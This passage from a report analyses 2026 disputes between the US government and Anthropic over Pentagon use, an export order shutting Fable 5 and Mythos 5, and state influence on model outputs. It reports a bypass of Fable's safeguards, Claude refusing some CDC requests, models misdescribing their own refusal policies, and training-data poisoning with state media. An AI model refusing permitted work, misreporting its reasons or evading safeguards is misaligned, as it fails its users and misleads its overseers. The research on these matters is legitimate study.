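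Outside the government, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, supports the argument. He filed the only outside brief on the Pentagon's side in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential system reserves control over lawful military uses.

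An incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, shows that the concern has some basis. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice, but safeguards designed for the general public had still interfered with the agency's work.

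Claude Gov had less of this weakness because the military's copies do not change after installation and Anthropic cannot access them. The government first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but within about a week it dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, and the government offered no evidence that they would miss such a flaw. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model, so the remaining difference was that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic.

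### Anthropic's reply and the California rulings

Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But it argued that a supplier may still decline to sell its product for a particular use, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. This argument depends on other vendors being available. If every company that could build a frontier model imposed the same two limits, the companies would in effect be setting military policy, and the government's argument about elected officials would be much stronger. By Hegseth's own account, the Pentagon had plenty of alternatives in February 2026.

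On 9 March Anthropic sued in California over the social media posts and the designation under the 2011 law. The same day, it filed a challenge in Washington to the designation under the 2018 law. The 2018 law gives an excluded company 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked the government from carrying out Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the 2011 law. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon could still lawfully switch providers.

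In her final ruling, on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Much of her evidence came from the government. Michael had written that the risk increased as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He wrote his memorandum on the first business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract, which is hard to reconcile with calling the company an unacceptable threat. Hegseth's two threats also conflicted, because using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic had kept similar restrictions for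 two years while the Pentagon praised its work and gave it security clearances.

Her ruling also bears on how much power a state has as a customer. American courts give the government more freedom to penalise speech by its employees and contractors than by the general public, because it has to be able to manage its own work. Lin held that this did not apply because the government had gone beyond ending a contract, as any customer might, and used its sovereign power to order other companies to shun Anthropic and to make a public example of it. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the test more lenient to the government. She drew on the Supreme Court's decision in the Vullo case to reject the government's claim that a contract dispute involves no protected speech.

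She found other faults. The government had given Anthropic no notice of its reasons and no chance to respond, although Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's misunderstanding of how its models work. The 2011 law was aimed at covert sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had declared that no milder measure would do, but the record did not show that anyone had considered one. Regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael, who held a different post, had written it.

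Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she repeated that the Pentagon could lawfully end its contracts with the company.

On 3 September Michael posted that the Pentagon still considered Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He was legally right, because Lin had no authority over the designation under the 2018 law.

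### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

The D.C. Circuit had refused on 8 April to suspend that designation while it considered the case. Its judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during the war with Iran. MeriTalk reported that defence contractors therefore still could not use Anthropic's models on Pentagon contracts.

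At the appeals court hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's lack of trust in Anthropic might be enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit majority upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

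The case depended largely on whether the 2018 law applies only to suppliers that intend harm. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, explains the court's reasoning in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Anthropic argued that Congress passed the law to stop hostile states and other bad actors. The majority read the law's verbs in their ordinary sense and found no requirement of bad intent, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". To "manipulate" a product can simply mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" can mean to decline to allow something. A supplier that openly forbids a use therefore falls within the law.

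Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce a term that the Pentagon considers unreasonably restrictive becomes a supply chain risk. Software licences commonly restrict how customers may use the product, so that reading would give the Pentagon a powerful threat in many ordinary negotiations. Frazier (2026) also argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to a narrower purpose.

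The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, because the 2011 law refers to an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system and the 2018 law uses the broader word "manipulate". Their views of the government's motives are harder to reconcile. Lin saw national security as a pretext for punishing a critic, whereas the D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon's judgement of the risk.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to have all its active judges rehear the case, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks they probably will, since the full court has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

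ABC News reported on the day of the September decision that Lin's ruling remained in effect. Together, the two decisions let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on those systems, but do not let it force defence companies to drop Claude from unrelated business. Other agencies do not have to obey Trump's order.

### What rivals did and what customers lost

Within hours of Anthropic's punishment, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In a memo to staff that *The Information* published, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused both of lying about the issues. Lin's ruling describes the deal only through this memo. The memo is weak evidence of whether OpenAI won real limits or gave up limits that Anthropic would not, because Amodei's company had just lost the business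 to OpenAI.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting their rival Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage open debate among the people who best understand the technology.

Most of the evidence of the effects on customers comes from Anthropic's own declarations, which the government did not rebut. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to defence. Trade associations told the court that their members had contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some had to rebuild products they sold to the government.

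Anthropic estimated that the full blacklist could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, so even a loss of $2 billion would be twenty times as large. Most of the government's leverage therefore came from its influence over other companies' spending.

That loss did not occur, and by the summer Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in estimated revenue. The government cited earlier signs of growth as proof that it had done no harm. Lin gave them little weight, because her injunction had been holding back most of the measures since March. But the designation under the 2018 law remained in effect, so the company's growth suggests that a ban limited to defence contracts does not by itself cripple a provider of this size. A smaller company that sold mainly to the military might not survive such a ban.

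Contractors may also go further than the law requires. After the September decision, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

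### How far the government depends on its suppliers

Trump wrote that the government did not need Anthropic's technology, but he threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during the six-month phase-out. In its Washington case, Anthropic argued that it was contradictory to require the company to keep supplying Claude while forbidding other contractors to use it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

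The month after the government labelled Anthropic a danger to national security, the company announced Mythos, a new model it was offering to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Within weeks of the April announcement, Amodei was discussing the model with senior White House officials, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Anthropic had some leverage because officials wanted the model.

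The Pentagon is better protected than the clinic that gets its letters through an API. It has copies of Claude Gov that Anthropic cannot alter or withdraw, it tests new versions itself, and it can buy from several companies. It still depends on those companies for better models, because an installed copy does not improve. Excluding Anthropic reduces the Pentagon's exposure to a supplier it distrusts, but leaves it with fewer suppliers and more dependent on each.

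## The June 2026 export order and government review before release

The Pentagon's blacklist worked by warning other companies away from Anthropic. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive American technology, sent Anthropic a letter that affected its customers far more directly. To comply, Anthropic switched off its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all users worldwide. The restrictions lasted 18 days. Before they ended, OpenAI also held back a new model at the government's request, although no law required it to.

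### The voluntary review of 2 June

When Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April, officials worried about its ability to find security flaws in software, which is as useful to attackers as to defenders. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

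A developer that takes part can ask whether an unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. The partners get the model early so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft the White House shelved in May would have allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. But the order's 30-day limit covers only the time before trusted partners receive the model, not how long the public may then have to wait.

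Trump's order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It creates no right that a company could enforce against the government in court, so a developer could not rely on it to sue over a review that ran past 30 days.

### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, has strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Before the release, Anthropic worked with the American government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers to try to break Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company said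 the government had approved the launch, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found a way around some of those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about this and told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day, according to Fortune (2026). Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

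The administration's and Anthropic's accounts of Friday 12 June differ more in tone than in substance. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it would not describe. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

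Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

### The legal mechanism

The letter relied on several layers of export law:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of products, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations.
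2. In these regulations, "technology" includes information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled product. Sending a design abroad can therefore be an export even if nothing physical crosses a border.
3. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, to that person's home country. If an engineer in Boston shows controlled designs to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats this "deemed export" as an export to India. Citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreigners.
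4. To impose a new control on everyone, the department would normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments. It can avoid this with an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence from now on.
5. The company must then apply for a licence, and can face penalties if it exports without one.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that allows is-informed letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the emerging-technology power before.

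The department has regularly sent is-informed letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment to restrict sales to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. But the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world.

These letters are fast partly because they leave out other departments. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through such a review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Two Democratic and two Republican House members had already questioned this in a letter to Lutnick, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo,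 2026). They asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the Commerce Department identifies an emerging technology and, if not, why he thought he could skip it.

### Why treating remote use as an export was new

When a clinic in Toronto asks Claude to draft a letter, only the notes and the draft cross the border, not the model. Before June 2026, the Commerce Department had consistently held that using software remotely in this way was not an export.

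Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department did not yet have this power. The opinions are better evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt about existing law.

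In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers what the government could have been controlling. Export law fits a model's weights best, and the Biden administration briefly put weights under export controls before the Trump administration dropped the rule. But customers never receive the weights of a closed model, so a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users. It would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to improve the safeguards.

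The government could also argue that some of a model's answers are controlled technology, such as a working program for breaking into a bank's computers. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify stopping all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block them, which was in dispute.

Rozenshtein nevertheless called the legal framework "facially plausible" and thought it stronger than the Pentagon's case for its supply chain designation. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing their use by foreign military intelligence. But that fear is a poor reason to cut off ordinary users, such as an accountant in Canada, and the firm found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

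If remote use counts as an export, the department's power extends well beyond Anthropic. Mayer Brown warns that any company selling AI-based cloud products could receive a similar letter, particularly if its tools find software vulnerabilities. American cloud companies serve much of the world, so the department could cut off foreign users of almost any such product without seizing computers or recalling copies of the software.

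### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick's letter did not forbid American citizens to use Fable. But Anthropic knew its customers mainly by account, payment details and network address, which can suggest where someone is, while the letter's restriction depended on nationality. A French student in Chicago counted as a foreigner under the order, but an American tourist in Paris did not. When a request comes through another company's software, Anthropic may see only that company's account, not who is using the software.

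The order took effect immediately. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Each mistake could have exposed it to penalties, so it disabled both models for all customers and left its older models running.

The letter also covered Anthropic's own staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, cite figures that put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading AI companies as high as 70 per cent, and argue that such a ban locks out most of these companies' engineers. Their argument overstates the effect, because many people born abroad are citizens or permanent residents, whom the deemed export rule does not cover. The order could still have kept many of Anthropic's researchers from using their own model.

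### Competing accounts of the trigger

David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI czar, gave the administration's account in a post on X the day after the order. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reported the post. Anthropic had given its account on the evening of 12 June in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

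| | The administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How serious the bypass was | It gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Sacks) | It exposed a few simple, minor flaws that were already known |
| Whether it was specific to Fable | A trusted partner got past the safeguards that separate Fable from the unrestricted model | Other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass |
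| What happened before the letter | Officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused | Officials gave only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass |
| The risk | Military intelligence users in China, Russia or similar countries could obtain the models (Lutnick) | Fable's risks were comparable to those of models already on the market |

Anthropic later published more detail from its own tests in support of its account. It tested several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and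 experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, but they signed it two days after the order, when the government had published none of its evidence.

Even a minor bypass might reasonably have worried officials. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so only safeguards kept Mythos's hacking abilities from the public, and if one team could get past them in one place, another might get further. Anthropic replied that it deliberately blocks many harmless requests to leave a safety margin, and that the bypass reached only into that margin. It had warned at launch that no safeguard is perfect. Much of the dispute was about how much evidence of danger the government should need before it acts. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

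Albergotti (2026) reported another explanation in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A person familiar with the matter told him that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the export controls, according to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*. Lutnick's reference to Chinese military intelligence is weak evidence for the report, because the regulation he used requires a risk of that kind.

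Kessler gave another explanation in July. He would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked by a congresswoman who had done the evaluation, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see how the centre's work supported a worldwide ban, unless the centre was concerned about the underlying model.

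Because of the Pentagon dispute, some people also suspected that the order was retaliation. Hegseth publicly celebrated it, and Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, Bessent rather than Hegseth was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and the Commerce Department withdrew the order in under three weeks. The published evidence does not establish whether the order was retaliation.

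### How Anthropic regained access

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms and kept the other restrictions in place, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, to government-approved customers, while the public still could not use the more heavily protected Fable.

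Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce". Anthropic said it was still working with the government to offer Mythos to more partners, at home and abroad, so officials kept a say in who could use that model even without a licence requirement.

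In return, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for releasing current and future models. In its announcement, it also promised government testers early access, staff to work alongside them and a large amount of computing power for their research. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported bypass more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the restored Fable is slightly more restrictive than before.

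Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick's letter gives no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Customers had no part in the settlement, although some had built products on Fable. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented one of those customers against the government.

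### Legion LegalTech v. United States

That customer was Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company. It had built its product on Fable and employed developers who worked from Canada. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion argued that no existing export classification covers models that run in the cloud. Legion also argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

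A customer sued, much as the publishers rather than the distributor had sued in the Rhode Island book case. Anthropic had strong reasons to negotiate because it needed the models back quickly and would need the government's goodwill for its next release.

The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court therefore ruled in the suit on whether using a model remotely is an export. The department did not have to defend its reading of the law and could use it again. The social media users in the Murthy case faced a similar difficulty when officials' pressure on the platforms subsided before the courts could rule on it. An order lasting a few weeks can do considerable damage and still end before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

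### From one letter to a regular practice

On 26 June, the same day as the partial exemption for Mythos, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to make the model generally available at once, but at the government's request it offered the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began his post about the change with "Bad news". OpenAI called the limit a short-term step. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

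There is no sign that the government sent OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. The executive order had encouraged this kind of cooperation, so OpenAI might have agreed anyway. But it decided two weeks after Anthropic lost its best models for refusing a similar request, while those models were still largely unavailable. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

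The administration finished the review framework by its deadline at the start of August, but the White House would not reveal what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). A coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the framework's publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that some large companies had seen a preview but open-source developers had largely been left out. A company that knows the rules can prepare for them while still training a model, but a small rival that does not know them may face an unexpected delay.

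De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable but objects to the secrecy. Roughly 100 organisations had early access to restricted models, and nobody had published how the government chose those organisations. She contrasts this with encryption export controls, where the government kept its own methods classified but published the key lengths at which controls applied, so companies could work out for themselves whether they needed a licence. She also reports that the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models.

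In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic uncertainties about the framework, including which models it covers and whether participating companies may also share models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

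On 29 September AI companies made a more public set of voluntary commitments when they and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are meant to be in place.

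These promises carry some legal risk for the companies that make them. After Democrats made large gains in the November elections, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advised AI companies to expect more scrutiny from Congress. It also advised them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these matched what they were telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

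### Is this a licensing system?

Under a licensing system, a company breaks the law if it sells a product without permission. By that definition, the United States does not license AI models. Trump's order rules out such a requirement, and De Mooy notes that a president cannot create one by executive order unless Congress has authorised it by law. No published rule penalises a company for releasing a model without review. The June letter did require a licence, but only for foreigners' use of two models from one company, and the requirement lasted less than three weeks.

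The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that is highly critical of Trump, calls the arrangement licensing in practice, arguing that the government decides what standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. Its strongest evidence is OpenAI's launch, because the company waited for approval that it had no legal duty to seek. Spencer Fane similarly thinks the threat of criminal penalties makes a voluntary system coercive.

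In some ways a developer would be better off with a formal licence. A person close to Anthropic said the government had approved Fable before its release, yet three days later the company had to withdraw it. If that is right, informal approval gave Anthropic very little protection. A licensing law would normally set out the conditions for granting and revoking approval, and would let the company challenge the decision. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe China's openly mandatory system, in which developers must pass a security assessment and register a model before offering it to the public. More than 700 generative models had completed this process by the end of 2025. Chinese developers at least know that they must apply, though the rules also control what models may say and so are a poor guide for a democracy.

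Favouritism is also hard to detect without public criteria for choosing "trusted partners". The Center for American Progress imagines an administration approving the Republican National Committee as a partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, and it acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same.

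Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to stop a release. Days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, provided there were safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic complained that the June order followed no transparent process set out in law. The Commerce Department had no such process to follow, and Just Security suggests that without broader AI safety rules it may have no option but to send private letters to individual companies.

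## Government influence over what models say and over users' data

When Anthropic switched off Fable in June 2026, its customers knew within hours. A government can also push a provider to change a model's answers or hand over what people have typed while the service keeps running, and users may never find out. The stricter filter on the restored Fable is a mild example, though Anthropic announced that change and it concerned hacking rather than opinions.

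### Where a provider can change a model's answers

A provider can shape a model's answers at four points. It selects the training data, the text the model learns from. It then trains the model on examples of preferred answers, which also teaches it what to refuse. Once the model is in service, the provider can add system instructions, which the model receives before the user's message. It can also use separate filters to block a request or an answer.

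| Point of control | What a provider could do | What users notice | Stays in the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add or remove sources | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Training for preferred answers | Reward refusals or an official account of events | A refusal or a slanted answer | Yes |
| System instructions | Tell the model to avoid or promote a topic | Nothing, unless the instructions become public | No |
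| Filters | Block requests or answers | Often an error message or an answer that vanishes | No |

Filters are the easiest controls to notice. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that filters in DeepSeek's official app can interrupt or overwrite an answer about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. System instructions are the quickest to change because the provider only has to edit text.

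A model's explanation of why it won't criticise a leader is not very reliable. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a report by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes models that claimed to have a general policy against criticising named leaders but then wrote flyers attacking Donald Trump and King Charles.

A state can influence training data without contacting any AI company, by filling the web with its own text. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a public collection of Chinese training text for passages from articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites,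 so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the material.

The researchers then gave Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Unscripted state media and ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect in the same direction.

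Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that researchers could not retrain closed American models, so they compared the models' answers in Chinese and English. Claude Opus was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese 88 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o 84 per cent. Part of that gap may come from the opinions of Chinese writers in general. Messing, one of the researchers, has since found that newer models reproduce state media phrases at higher rates than the models in the original study.

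### China's content rules

China openly regulates what AI models say. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, sets out the main duties. Article 4 requires AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch.

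In 2024 a Chinese standards committee issued a technical standard that sets tests for these duties. A company must prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The company must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including questions about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. A model that refused every question about China would therefore fail, which gives developers a reason to teach models approved answers as well as refusals.

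The number of registered services grew from 346 in April 2025 (Hogue-Spears, *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*) to 611 that November (CEIAS, *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*). Hogue-Spears writes that the measures apply to services for the Chinese public and exempt research and internal tools. A company could in principle publish different weights abroad, but training one model that satisfies the regulator is cheaper than training two.

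The regulator also inspects companies after they file, and has influenced both their training data and their filters. It reported that during a campaign between April and July 2025, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, while 360 and another company improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content.

Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. That month the government issued a non-binding safety framework that grades systems by capability and scale of use, and it later added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Hogue-Spears expects Beijing to keep extending the filing system, perhaps by testing models' hacking ability. Beijing has also discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

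### Political questions put to Chinese and other models

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five other models, in most cases 100 times each. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. The Chinese models refused to answer more often, but the gap was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot explain all of it. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

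This comparison cannot separate the effect of regulation from other differences between companies. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) controlled for a model's general caution by changing only the setting of each request. The study used 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, set in equal numbers in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place. Moonshot's Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

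*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts based on 50 harmless political statements and 50 well-documented claims critical of China, using four wordings for each.

| Test | Chinese models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Refused questions on Chinese politics, asked in Chinese (Pan and Xu) | 10–60% | 0–3% |
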